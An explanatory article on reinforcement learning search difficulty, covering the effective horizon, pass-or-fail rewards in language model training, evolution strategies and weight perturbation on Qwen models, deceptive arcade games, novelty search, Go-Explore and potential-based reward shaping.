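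Wide neighbourhoods are a disadvantage when good solutions are finely tuned. On the simulated running robot, gradient-based methods reached higher returns even when the task never changed. The evolution strategy also failed on plateaus. When the researchers reversed the actions in two control tasks, all its noisy copies scored about the same at the switch, so it had no direction to follow and learned only one ordering of the actions. The genetic algorithm learned both, probably because its archive was more spread out.

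DeepSea, an environment with a single rewarded path, was harder still. The genetic algorithm found the path again after only 11% of changes to the action map. Adding a reward for unusual behaviour raised this to 57%.

### The effective horizon

Slices do not predict in advance whether an agent will learn. Laidlaw, Russell and Dragan (2023), in *Bridging Reinforcement Learning Theory and Practice with the Effective Horizon*, proposed a measure that does not use neighbours at all. It is based on how much search a very simple planning method needs. At each step of an episode, the method works as follows:

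1. Try every possible sequence of the next k actions.
2. After each sequence, act at random until the episode ends. Do this m times and average the total reward.
3. Keep the first action of the best sequence and go on to the next step.

With A actions per step and T steps per episode, this takes T² · A^k · m steps, or T² · A^H, where H = k + log_A m. The effective horizon is the smallest H that gives the method at least a 50% chance of finding the best policy. It is roughly the number of steps an agent has to plan ahead exhaustively before random play becomes a good enough guide.

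One step of lookahead is sometimes not enough. Suppose the left action gives a reward of 0.6, while the right action leads to a second choice between rewards of 1 and 0. Random play after the right action averages 0.5, so a search with k = 1 goes left. A search with k = 2 compares complete action sequences and finds the reward of 1.

The number of random runs needed also matters. In a 20-step combination lock with two actions, random play after a correct first action opens the lock with probability 1/2^19. Hundreds of thousands of runs may pass before the correct action looks better than the wrong one, so the effective horizon is about as long as the lock. If each correct action instead earns a point until the first mistake, a correct first action followed by random play earns about 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + … = 2 points, while a wrong one earns nothing, so a few runs are enough to tell them apart.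 The number of runs needed is the same if all the points are awarded at the end, because the method uses only each run's total.

Laidlaw and colleagues tested the measure on 155 deterministic environments: 67 based on Atari games, 55 game levels from the Procgen benchmark and 33 small grid worlds. They shortened some environments so that a program could list every state, and some had tens of millions. In 104 of the 155, the action that was best when followed by random play was also the best action overall. PPO found an optimal policy within five million steps in 80 of these 104 (77%), but in only 15 of the other 51 (29%).

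The table compares how well different formulas predicted the number of steps that PPO and DQN, another standard method, needed. Accuracy is the share of environments where the formula correctly predicted success or failure, given the best possible cut-off.

| Predictor | Rank correlation, PPO | Accuracy, PPO | Rank correlation, DQN | Accuracy, DQN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worst case (try all sequences) | 0.24 | 63% | 0.15 | 76% |
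| Number of states and actions | 0.26 | 67% | 0.31 | 77% |
| Exhaustive planning only, no random play | 0.69 | 75% | 0.58 | 85% |
| Effective horizon | 0.81 | 86% | 0.74 | 86% |

Always predicting success would be right 61% of the time for PPO and 75% for DQN, so the worst-case formula is almost useless, and the 86% accuracy for DQN is a smaller improvement than it appears. The effective horizon ranked environments by difficulty for one algorithm about as well as the other algorithm's results did. Its estimates of the number of training steps needed were less precise, typically off by a factor of 31 for PPO and 67 for DQN. For the first 50 steps of the Atari game Freeway, the bound on the effective horizon H is 10.2, which gives an estimate of about 180 million training steps. Both algorithms needed fewer than 1.5 million, but the worst-case formula gives about 10^25.

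The measure also partly predicted how reward shaping changed learning time. Across 77 shaped versions of the grid worlds, the correlation between predicted and actual changes was 0.48 for PPO and 0.35 for DQN. For DQN, the formula without random play had a higher correlation, 0.70.

To introduce chance, Laidlaw, Zhu and colleagues (2023), in *The Effective Horizon Explains Deep RL Performance in Stochastic Environments*, changed the same environments so that the agent's previous action repeated 25% of the time. In more than half, choosing the action that would be best if all later actions were random still earned at least 95% of the best return. They also built a learning algorithm that explores only at random and looks only a few steps ahead. It found an optimal policy in 85% of the cases where both PPO and DQN did, and in none where both failed.

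Like fitness distance correlation, the effective horizon is easier to calculate after the problem has been solved, because calculating it exactly requires a complete list of states and rewards. It also leaves out generalisation, where an agent uses what worked in one state to act in similar ones. But it explains why many games with astronomically many action sequences are easy. Random play in these games gives a graded signal, much as learning during life created a slope around the needle in Hinton and Nowlan's model.

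### Can pass-or-fail rewards trap a language model?

Developers now train language models with a similar kind of reward. The model writes its reasoning and an answer, a program checks the answer, and training makes successful responses more likely. The reward usually depends only on the final answer, so no intermediate step gets its own score. Practitioners often describe stalled training as being trapped in a local optimum.

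In *RLVR Landscapes for Iterated Multiplications Can Be Benign*, Rubin and Ringel (2026) examined whether such traps exist in a simple task. The model reads a sequence of symbols and must combine them one after another using a fixed multiplication table. It writes one symbol per step and gets a reward of 1 only if the last one is right. Their simplest policy is a table that gives the symbol to write for each combination of current input, previously written symbol and position.

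When the task is to report the parity of two input bits, this table has six entries. Two give the first written bit, y_1, for each value of the first input, x_1. Four give the answer for each combination of y_1 and the second input, x_2. Suppose all entries start at 0.

| Change to the table | Share of correct answers |
|---|---|
| None (the answer is always 0) | 1/2 |
| Answer 1 if x_2 = 0 and y_1 = 1 | 1/2, because y_1 is never 1 |
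| Answer 1 if x_2 = 1 and y_1 = 0 | 1/2, because the answer is now x_2 |
| Write y_1 = 1 if x_1 = 1 | 1 |

A search that accepts equal scores can cross this plateau, but one that requires an improvement at every step cannot take this route. Longer sequences have far larger plateaus. Rubin and Ringel's counts imply that there are about a billion tables for eight input bits. Of these, 98% score exactly one half and only 128 are perfect.

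Rubin and Ringel prove that, if the inputs are uniformly random and each position has its own entries, any table can be turned into a perfect one through single changes that never lower the reward. The theorem covers any multiplication table in which every row and column contains each symbol once, but it does not limit how many changes are needed. In their experiments, however, a random search that accepted equal scores consistently found perfect tables, including for policies that saw more of the input.

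Standard reinforcement learning did much worse on the same problems, even when the researchers calculated its updates exactly. It adjusts the probabilities of choices instead of the choices themselves. If every entry is a coin flip, changing one entry cannot raise the reward, because the rest of the chain stays random, so the update doesn't favor either value. Replacing 2% of the entries at random from time to time often helped, as did a strong entropy bonus, which is an extra reward for keeping choices random.

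Rubin and Ringel found real traps when they changed the assumptions. When all positions shared one table, most training runs encountered a local optimum, though the barriers around it were tiny. When each input symbol tended to repeat the previous one, only about 12% of starting points led to a local optimum, but the barriers were large.

They also trained small transformers, the type of network behind language models, from scratch. With an entropy bonus of 0.1 or less, no run beat chance on sequences of eight symbols. With a bonus of 0.3, and training that moved gradually from short to long sequences, five of eight runs on one task and three of eight on another exceeded 95%, and some went on to sequences of 18 or 20 symbols. That bonus is 10 to 100 times larger than usual and would probably damage a pretrained model. Training can therefore stall even when there is no local optimum, but the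 proof covers only small tables, not large language models.

### When the reward almost never comes

A plateau becomes more of a problem when the model almost never earns the reward. In *Evolution Strategies at Scale*, Qiu, Gan and colleagues (2025) studied this on Countdown, a puzzle where the model must reach a target by doing arithmetic on given numbers. They compared an evolution strategy applied to all the model's weights with two reinforcement learning methods, PPO and GRPO. GRPO compares a group of answers to the same question. The table gives the percentage of puzzles solved by four versions of Qwen 2.5, a family of fairly small and by now old models. The GRPO column shows the better result from two group sizes.

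| Model size (weights) | Before training | PPO | GRPO | Evolution strategy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 14.4 |
| 1.5 billion | 0.7 | 14.2 | 14.8 | 37.3 |
| 3 billion | 10.0 | 20.1 | 32.5 | 60.5 |
| 7 billion | 31.2 | 55.1 | 54.2 | 66.8 |

The smallest model faces something close to a needle problem. If it had a 0.1% chance of solving each puzzle and the only reward were pass or fail, only 3% of groups of 30 answers would contain a correct one. In the other groups, every answer would get the same reward, so GRPO would have nothing to compare. At a 0.7% chance, where reinforcement learning made real progress, 19% of groups would contain a correct answer.

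The evolution strategy scores whole models instead of individual answers. The weights move toward noisy copies that solve a few more puzzles than the others, without anyone having to work out which word in an answer made the difference. Qiu and colleagues tuned reinforcement learning's settings separately for each model but used a single configuration for the evolution strategy, so in that respect the comparison was not biased against reinforcement learning. But these results come from one type of puzzle.

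The number of copies is more surprising than the scores. Earlier evolution strategies used 10,000 or more copies per generation for networks with at most a few million weights, and theoretical work suggested that the computation needed would rise steeply with the number of weights. Qiu and colleagues needed only 30 copies for models with billions of weights. If helpful changes were extremely rare, 30 random copies would almost never include one.

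### Does pretraining fill the neighbourhood with solutions?

Pretraining, in which a language model learns to predict large amounts of text before any training on rewards, may make helpful changes to its weights common. In *Neural Thickets*, Gan and Isola (2026) tested this by measuring solution density, the probability that adding a little random noise to all the weights improves a model's score by at least a given margin. Among Qwen 2.5 models with 0.5 billion to 32 billion weights, solution density rose steadily with size for several margins.

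Density determines how many random guesses a search needs. If one perturbation in a hundred is good enough, 69 guesses give an even chance of finding one. If only one in a million is, it takes about 693,000. This is close to Hernández-Orallo's measure of difficulty, except that policies are sampled from the area around a trained network instead of according to program length.

Gan and Isola then used random guessing as a training method. They made 5,000 copies of a model with random noise added to the weights, scored each on a small set of training questions, kept the best 50 and let them vote on new questions. With the same amount of training computation, this mostly matched or beat PPO, GRPO and evolution strategies on mathematics, programming, story writing and chemistry, for models of 0.5 billion to 8 billion weights. Voting takes 50 times as much computation per answer, and some of the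 methods it was compared with answer only once. In 2001, Schmidhuber, Hochreiter and Bengio found that random guessing could solve some benchmarks of the time, and concluded that those benchmarks were too easy.

The good solutions were mostly specialists. When Gan and Isola scored 500 perturbed copies on seven tasks, copies that did better on one task often did worse on others, and this specialisation increased with model size. The neighbourhood is therefore dense with solutions to different tasks, which is why voting among several copies helps.

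A small experiment suggests that varied pretraining produces the dense neighbourhood of good solutions. Gan and Isola took a network that predicts the next value of simple curves and tested 1,000 random perturbations of it on a straight line. Without pretraining, the perturbations hardly changed its predictions, so no good solution was near. After pretraining on many kinds of curve, the perturbations produced many different continuations, some of which fitted the line well. After pretraining only on straight lines, the network was already nearly perfect, and random perturbations could not improve it.

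Their pictures of the landscape are weaker evidence than the density figures. The pictures project 1,000 perturbed models onto a random plane, where small models appear to sit on a peak and large ones in a valley with higher ground nearby. In a space with billions of dimensions, random perturbations are all about equally far from the centre and from one another, so two points that touch in the picture are really about as far apart as any other two. The colours show how many perturbations helped, but not whether performance changes smoothly between them.

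It is also unclear how much new ability the density represents. Gan and Isola attribute the gains partly to better reasoning and partly to better formatting of answers, which can raise a benchmark score without improving reasoning. Larger models also start from a higher score. A model that solves 31% of puzzles probably comes close to solving many more of the others than a model that solves 0.1%, so the same amount of noise can turn more of its wrong answers into correct ones.

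Pretraining therefore turns some needle problems into searches that random guessing can solve, at least when the goal is to improve on something a large model already does fairly well. The evidence is weaker for tasks that the model almost never completes. The evolution strategy raised the smallest Qwen model from 0.1% to 14.4%, but through many successive small updates. In Gan and Isola's measurements, models of that size had few good solutions nearby.

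## What happens when reward misleads an agent, and what gets it past?

An agent that almost never earns a reward has little to learn from. Other agents earn reward early and often, but that reward draws them away from behaviour that would earn more. Such misleading reward is the counterpart of a trap function in evolutionary search, where scores rise towards a string that is not the best one.

### Misleading reward and misspecified reward

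A reward misleads an agent if the reward the agent collects early draws it towards a policy with a lower return than another available policy. With a misspecified reward, by contrast, even the policy with the highest return does something nobody wanted.

A single reward can be both misleading and misspecified. *First return, then explore* (Ecoffet, Huizinga and colleagues, 2020) describes a household robot that has to reach a coffee machine. If the robot is rewarded only on arrival, it may never find the reward. If it is rewarded for being close to the machine in a straight line, it gets feedback at every step, but it may drive into a dead end near the machine and stay there. This second reward is misleading, because the robot would score more if it found the way round. The reward is also misspecified if the highest-scoring route involves knocking over furniture or driving through a wall.

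Better search helps when a reward is misleading but makes things worse when it is misspecified. Anderson, Stephenson and colleagues point out in *Deceptive Games* (2018) that an agent with unlimited computing power could not fall for a misleading reward, because it could compare all possible action sequences. The same agent would be certain to find the flaw in a misspecified reward.

The size of a single penalty can determine whether a reward is misleading or misspecified. *Go-Explore* (Ecoffet, Huizinga and colleagues, 2019) describes a robot that looks for survivors after a disaster and loses points for damaging itself. Suppose a complete search earns 10 points for finding a survivor and loses 4 for damage. Searching then returns 6 points, but a robot that has damaged itself several times without finding anyone may learn to stand still for 0 points, so the reward is misleading. If the damage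 penalty is 12 points instead, standing still has the highest return, and the reward is misspecified.

### Games built to mislead

Anderson and colleagues wrote a set of small arcade games to find out which programs are misled by which kinds of reward. They ran each of 36 programs from a general game-playing competition ten times on each of 11 levels. The programs could simulate the consequences of any action before taking it, but they had too little time (40 milliseconds per move in the competition) to explore every possible sequence of moves.

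The games exploit three shortcuts that programs use. A greed trap catches programs that look only a short way ahead. A smoothness trap catches programs that expect good solutions to lie near each other, by hiding a good solution among many bad ones. A generality trap breaks a rule that has held so far. The table shows how many runs met the researchers' standard for good play on seven of the levels.

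| Level | What draws the agent in | What earns more | Good runs, of 360 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeceptiCoins 1 | Coins close by, on a path that closes behind the agent | Another path with more coins | 116 |
| Flower | Picking seeds at once for almost nothing | Waiting until a flower is worth up to 10 points | 133 |
| Invest | Keeping one's points | Paying a banker who later returns more | 124 |
| SisterSaviour | 2 points for killing a hostage | Rescuing all three for 1 point each, which gives the power to defeat enemies worth 14 | 14 |
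| DeceptiZelda 1 | A safe exit worth 1 point | A dangerous route to an exit worth 10 | 4 |
| WaferThinMints 1 | 1 point for each item eaten | Stopping after nine, because the tenth is fatal | 235 |
| WaferThinMints 2 | The same, with an exit that wins the game | Eating nine before leaving | 48 |

No program played well on every level, and the best ones had at least one good run on eight of the 11 levels. A simple greedy search played well in all ten runs of DeceptiCoins 1 and in nine of ten runs of a game called Butterflies, but had no good runs on any other level. The program with the best overall results had only two good runs on Butterflies. The difficulty of a game therefore depends partly on which program plays it, as the difficulty of a landscape depends on the operator.

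The three categories describe the games better than they predict which programs fail. Three otherwise competent programs did very badly on WaferThinMints 1, and Anderson and colleagues infer that these programs generalise from earlier items. But hill climbing, simulated annealing and greedy search also scored zero there, and none of them generalises, so failing the level does not show that a program generalises. The researchers expected genetic algorithms to be vulnerable to smoothness traps, but in a second experiment, with 25 programs and 20 runs each, the five genetic algorithms produced 11 of the 24 good runs on the two DeceptiZelda levels. These numbers are small, and the most successful program there combined several methods.

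### Learning that makes an agent worse

The programs in those tests planned ahead but mostly did not learn from one game to the next. In *"Superstition" in the Network*, Bontrager, Khalifa and colleagues (2019) used A2C, the older reinforcement learning method from the cliff experiments, to train agents on four of the games. They trained five agents per level for five million frames and compared them with six planning programs.

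| Game | A2C's average score | Best planner | Worst planner |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeceptiCoins, largest level | 2.0 | 4.0 | 1.2 |
| Invest | 69.6 | 190.1 | 1.0 |
| Flower | 228.9 | 605.0 | 6.8 |
| WaferThinMints | −6.2 | 8.8 | −5.2 |

A2C learned to take the better path on the two smaller DeceptiCoins levels. On the largest level, it settled on the worse path, which starts next to the agent, so random early play usually ends up there.

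In Flower, A2C's score rose and then fell during training. At first the agent collected flowers clumsily, which gave them time to grow. As it learned a quick circuit through all of them, it picked them before they were worth much. To recover, it would have had to give up the immediate reward for each pick.

In Invest, each banker takes points at once and pays back more later. Untrained agents scored fairly well because they bumped into all three bankers by accident. During training they learned to avoid the immediate loss and stopped using the bankers one by one. Later they went back to the banker with the shortest delay, who turns 3 points into 5 after 30 time steps. Another banker turns 7 into 15 after 60 steps, twice the profit per step, but the agents never learned to use that one.

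The agents also learned to run to a far corner after investing, wait there for the payment and run back. Getting to the corner took about as long as the payment delay, so they arrived at about the same time as the reward. Standing next to the banker would have let them reinvest sooner. Bontrager and colleagues compare this to B. F. Skinner's pigeons, which developed odd rituals when a machine fed them at regular intervals regardless of what they did.

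### Novelty search

Novelty search removes the misleading signal by ignoring the objective altogether. Lehman and Stanley (2011), in *Abandoning Objectives*, give the method:

1. Choose a description of behaviour, such as the place where a robot ends up.
2. Run each candidate and record its description.
3. Score the candidate by its average distance to the k most similar behaviours in the current population and in an archive of earlier ones.
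4. Add the candidate to the archive if its score is above a threshold.
5. Select the highest-scoring candidates as parents for the next generation.

Suppose four robots stop at positions 0, 1, 2 and 10 in a corridor, and each robot's score is its average distance to its two nearest neighbours (k = 2). The scores are 1.5, 1, 1.5 and 8.5, so the robot at 10 becomes a parent regardless of where the goal is. Once many robots have stopped near 10, stopping there no longer scores well.

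Lehman and Stanley tested the method on simulated robots that had to find their way through a maze. A neural network controlled each robot, and an evolutionary algorithm called NEAT started with small networks and gradually added connections. In the ordinary version, robots that ended closer to the goal had higher fitness, so dead ends near the goal acted as local optima. Each method had 40 runs per maze, with up to 250,000 evaluations per run.

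| What selection rewards | Medium maze | Hard maze |
|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 40 runs solved, 18,274 evaluations on average | 39 runs solved, 35,109 evaluations on average |
| Closeness to the goal | 40 runs solved, 56,334 evaluations on average | 3 runs solved |
| Nothing (random fitness) | 21 runs solved | 4 runs solved |

In the hard maze, rewarding closeness to the goal worked no better than random selection. Novelty search does more than search at random, since random selection failed in nearly every run that novelty search solved.

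Novelty search also worked on a simulated two-legged robot that had to walk as far as possible in 15 seconds. Rewarding distance favours robots that fall forward as far as they can, which does not lead to walking. Over 50 runs, novelty search produced walkers that covered 4.04 metres on average, compared with 2.88 metres for selection by distance. The best walkers covered 13.7 and 6.8 metres respectively. In later experiments by Gravina and colleagues, on four hand-designed mazes and 60 generated ones, novelty search also outperformed selection by closeness to the goal.

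### When novelty search fails

Novelty search depends on limits to what a candidate can do. Lehman and Stanley removed two outer walls from the hard maze, so robots could drive off into empty space and always end up somewhere new without learning anything about the maze. Novelty search then solved the maze in only 5 of 100 runs. Selecting for closeness to the goal did no better, solving it in 2 of 100.

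The way behaviour is described matters as much as the walls, but the length of the description does not. Recording the robot's position 200 times per run, which gives 400 numbers instead of two, did not significantly slow the search in the closed maze. Novelty search also solved the maze consistently when the description distinguished only four squares, although the worst grid, with 16 squares, took about three times as many evaluations as the original description.

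Novelty search did worse when the description of behavior lumped together places that were far apart. In one test, Lehman and Stanley described each robot only by its distance from the goal, which made novelty depend on the objective again. A robot in a dead end then counted as the same as a robot equally far from the goal on the correct route, so the search could discard the one it needed. Only 11 of 40 runs succeeded.

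### Keeping the best of each kind

Lehman and Stanley acknowledge that novelty search has no reason to improve a solution once it has found it. Quality-diversity methods keep the pressure to improve, but apply it only among similar candidates. MAP-Elites, one of the best known, works as follows:

1. Divide the possible behaviours into cells.
2. Pick an occupied cell at random and mutate the candidate stored there.
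3. Run the new candidate to find its cell and its return.
4. Store it if the cell is empty or if it beats the candidate already there.

A poor candidate of an unusual kind survives because it competes only within its own cell. On the 20-bit trap, for example, there could be one cell for each possible number of 1s, 21 in all. Strings with 19 ones score worst, but one of them keeps its place, and flipping its only 0 gives the best string. With one-bit flips, the search needs at most about 1,500 evaluations on average, whereas the (1+1) evolutionary algorithm needs about 10^26. The search is this fast because the cells suit the problem. If the best string were a random one of those with ten 1s, these cells would not help to find it.

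### Go-Explore

Go-Explore keeps a similar archive of the situations an agent reaches during a game. It targets two Atari games that earlier agents had failed to solve. In Montezuma's Revenge, an agent must often make hundreds of precise moves between rewards. Pitfall has only 32 rewards in 255 rooms, and many actions lose a few points, so ordinary agents learned to stand still or move back and forth near the start.

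A common remedy was to give agents an extra reward for reaching unfamiliar situations. Ecoffet and colleagues identify two reasons why this often falls short. The first is detachment. An agent explores half of one maze, drifts into another and uses up the extra reward there. By then it has forgotten how to get back to where it stopped exploring the first maze, and the path there no longer gives extra reward. The second is derailment. Agents usually explore by mixing in random actions, which can also keep them from returning to a promising place. If 5% of actions are random and a place is 100 precise moves away, the agent gets there without a random action only 0.6% of the time.

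The method separates returning from exploring:

1. Group similar game situations into cells and keep an archive with the best known route to each.
2. Choose a cell, with a preference for rarely visited or otherwise promising ones.
3. Return to it without any random actions. In a simulator, the program can simply restore a saved state.
4. Explore from there, for example with 100 random moves that usually repeat the previous one.
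5. Add every new cell to the archive, and replace a stored route if the new one scores higher or is shorter.
6. Train a neural network to follow the best routes in a version of the game with random disturbances, since a fixed list of moves would fail there.

An agent that opens a combination lock by replaying the steps it knows and then trying a new one does much the same thing.

The table gives average scores from the 2020 version. In the first Go-Explore row, the cells are shrunken screen images. In the other two, they are hand-chosen and record the agent's room and position, and in Montezuma's Revenge also its level and keys.

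| Player | Montezuma's Revenge | Pitfall |
|---|---|---|
| Best earlier method | 11,618 | 0 |
| Average human | 4,753 | 6,463 |
| Go-Explore, cells from screen images | 43,791 | 6,954 |
| Go-Explore, hand-chosen cells | 1,731,645 | 102,571 |
| Go-Explore, hand-chosen cells, without restoring saved states | 97,728 | 20,093 |

The highest possible score in Pitfall is about 112,000, and the human record in Montezuma's Revenge was 1.2 million. The best earlier method and all three versions of Go-Explore faced the same kind of random disturbance in the final test.

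Hand-chosen cells raised the score about 40-fold in Montezuma's Revenge and 15-fold in Pitfall. In the last row of the table, a trained policy walks the agent back to the chosen cell, so the method does not need a simulator that can restore saved states. This version still beat the earlier methods and average human scores, but by a much smaller margin. Its scores were still rising when training ended, so giving up saved states may lower scores less than the table suggests.

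Go-Explore also solved a simulated robotics task in which an arm earned a reward only for putting an object on the right shelf. PPO found no rewards in a billion frames. Another agent earned extra reward for reaching unfamiliar situations, which were defined using the same cells as in Go-Explore. It also failed, apparently because its random actions kept it from gripping the object reliably. The policies trained on Go-Explore's routes succeeded in 99% of trials.

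### Shaping that leaves the best policy alone

The third remedy is reward shaping, which adds extra rewards to guide the agent, but careless additions can turn a sound reward into a misspecified one. Suppose a warehouse robot takes one step to pick up a parcel, two to carry it to the dock, one to put it down for 1 point, and two to go back. It earns 1 point every six steps. The designer then adds 0.6 points for every pick-up. Delivering parcels now earns 1.6 points per six steps, or 0.27 per step, while picking up a parcel and putting it straight back down earns 0.6 points per two steps, or 0.30 per step. With any pick-up bonus above 0.5 points, the best policy no longer delivers anything.

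Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, show how to avoid the problem. The designer gives every state s a number Φ(s), its potential. When the agent moves from s to s′, it receives the extra reward

γ · Φ(s′) − Φ(s),

where γ is the discount factor, a number below 1 by which each further step of delay reduces the value of a reward. The total extra reward for a run through states s_0, s_1, s_2 and so on is

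(γΦ(s_1) − Φ(s_0)) + γ(γΦ(s_2) − Φ(s_1)) + γ²(γΦ(s_3) − Φ(s_2)) + …

In the discounted sum of the extra rewards, γΦ(s_1) appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, as does every later term except the last. After T steps, the sum is γ^T · Φ(s_T) − Φ(s_0). If the potential is bounded, the first part goes to zero as T grows, so the extra reward adds up to −Φ(s_0) whatever the agent does. Every policy's return shifts by the same amount, and the best policy stays the best. If the task ends, the final state needs a potential of zero for this to hold.

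The designer could assign a potential of 0.6 to states in which the robot holds a parcel and zero to all others. With γ close to 1, picking up a parcel then earns about 0.6 and putting it down loses 0.6, so doing both repeatedly gains nothing. Ng and colleagues also prove that any other kind of extra reward changes the best policy in some tasks.

Because the shaping terms cancel, every return from a given start shifts by the same amount, and the return landscape keeps all its peaks, plateaus and misleading slopes. An evolutionary search that scores each policy only by its full return gains nothing from this kind of shaping, because it can help only learners that use the individual rewards within a run.

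A safe potential may not help the agent learn. If the coffee robot's potential is higher the closer it is to the machine, the best policy still reaches the machine, but a learner that looks only a few steps ahead drives into the dead end. The ideal potential is the best return obtainable from each state. With it, every best action earns exactly zero on average and every other action earns less, so an agent needs to look only one step ahead, but knowing that potential requires having already solved the task.

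### Shaping results from 2026

*SLOPE* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) approaches the ideal by letting the agent learn its own potential. The potential is a slowly updated copy of the agent's estimates of future reward, which are biased upwards so that many failures do not outweigh a rare success. The method beat leading alternatives on more than 30 simulated tasks and also worked on real robots. However, the guarantee holds only for a fixed potential, and this one changes during training. The method also uses demonstrations and other changes to training, so the overall gains do not measure the effect of shaping alone.

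A more controlled comparison found little benefit. In *Understanding Reward Shaping in Planning*, Shuhailo, Ghaffari and colleagues (2026) trained PPO with nine different rewards on planning problems from nine domains, keeping everything else the same. PPO solved 41.6% of the problems with a potential based on a standard estimate of the distance to the goal, and 40.4% with a reward only at the end. The potential helped in a block-stacking domain (70.2% against 62.9%) but did slightly worse in several others, and it often led to longer solutions. Some of the other rewards did much worse, with as few as 23.5% of the problems solved. The researchers ran each setting only three times and measured success on the training problems, so the result is weak evidence about other domains or learning methods.

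Sometimes a simple change to the reward is enough to get an agent unstuck. The algorithm that beats local search on OneMax has a setting, λ, that determines how many strings it tests in each round. In theory, λ should rise as the search nears the optimum, to about 10 when one of 100 bits is still wrong. Nguyen, Le and colleagues (2025), in *On the Importance of Reward Design in Reinforcement Learning-based Dynamic Algorithm Configuration*, trained an agent to choose λ. Its reward in each round was the gain in fitness minus the number of evaluations, which is about 2λ. Near the optimum, a round with λ = 10 loses about 20 points for evaluations and gains at most one, and the agent got stuck choosing λ = 1 almost everywhere. When the researchers added a constant to every reward, the agent explored more and learned policies that beat the theoretical recommendation at every problem size they tested.

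Adding a constant to every reward is always safe in a task that never ends, because the constant equals the shaping reward for a potential that is the same in every state. In a task that ends, it favours longer or shorter runs. The OneMax runs end when the algorithm finds the best string, so the good result there isn't guaranteed on other problems.

### Does an agent without a final goal need a search without an objective?

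Novelty search looks well suited to an agent that never finishes. Lehman and Stanley present it as a form of open-ended search and compare it with natural evolution, which also has no final objective. It can run forever, and no step involves checking whether a solution is complete.

But an agent without a final goal still has an objective, which is its return. Lehman and Stanley's mazes had an end point, and the researchers checked whether each robot had reached it to decide when to stop. Novelty search could find the end point because it described each robot's behaviour by its final position, so reaching the end point was one of the new behaviours it could discover. We can't tell from a warehouse robot's final position how many parcels it has moved, so a search for new final positions need not find robots that move many parcels.

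Someone therefore has to choose a better description, and each obvious choice has a known weakness. If the description records the number of parcels moved, novelty search looks for new values of the return, much like the version that solved the maze in only 11 of 40 runs. If it records the robot's whole route, the robot can keep finding new but pointless routes, as in the maze without outer walls. Lehman and Stanley suggest ignoring aspects of behaviour unrelated to the objective, but a designer has to know the objective to do this. Defining novelty therefore still requires much of the knowledge that was in the score.

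Seeking novelty is also risky for an agent that has only one life and cannot restart, since pulling an unfamiliar lever may permanently break its machine. Anderson and colleagues note that a game designer could punish exploration itself.

Quality diversity suits the warehouse robot better because the robot's goal is a higher return. The method uses novelty to decide which policies to keep for further search and return to decide which one to use. The designer must still choose the cells.
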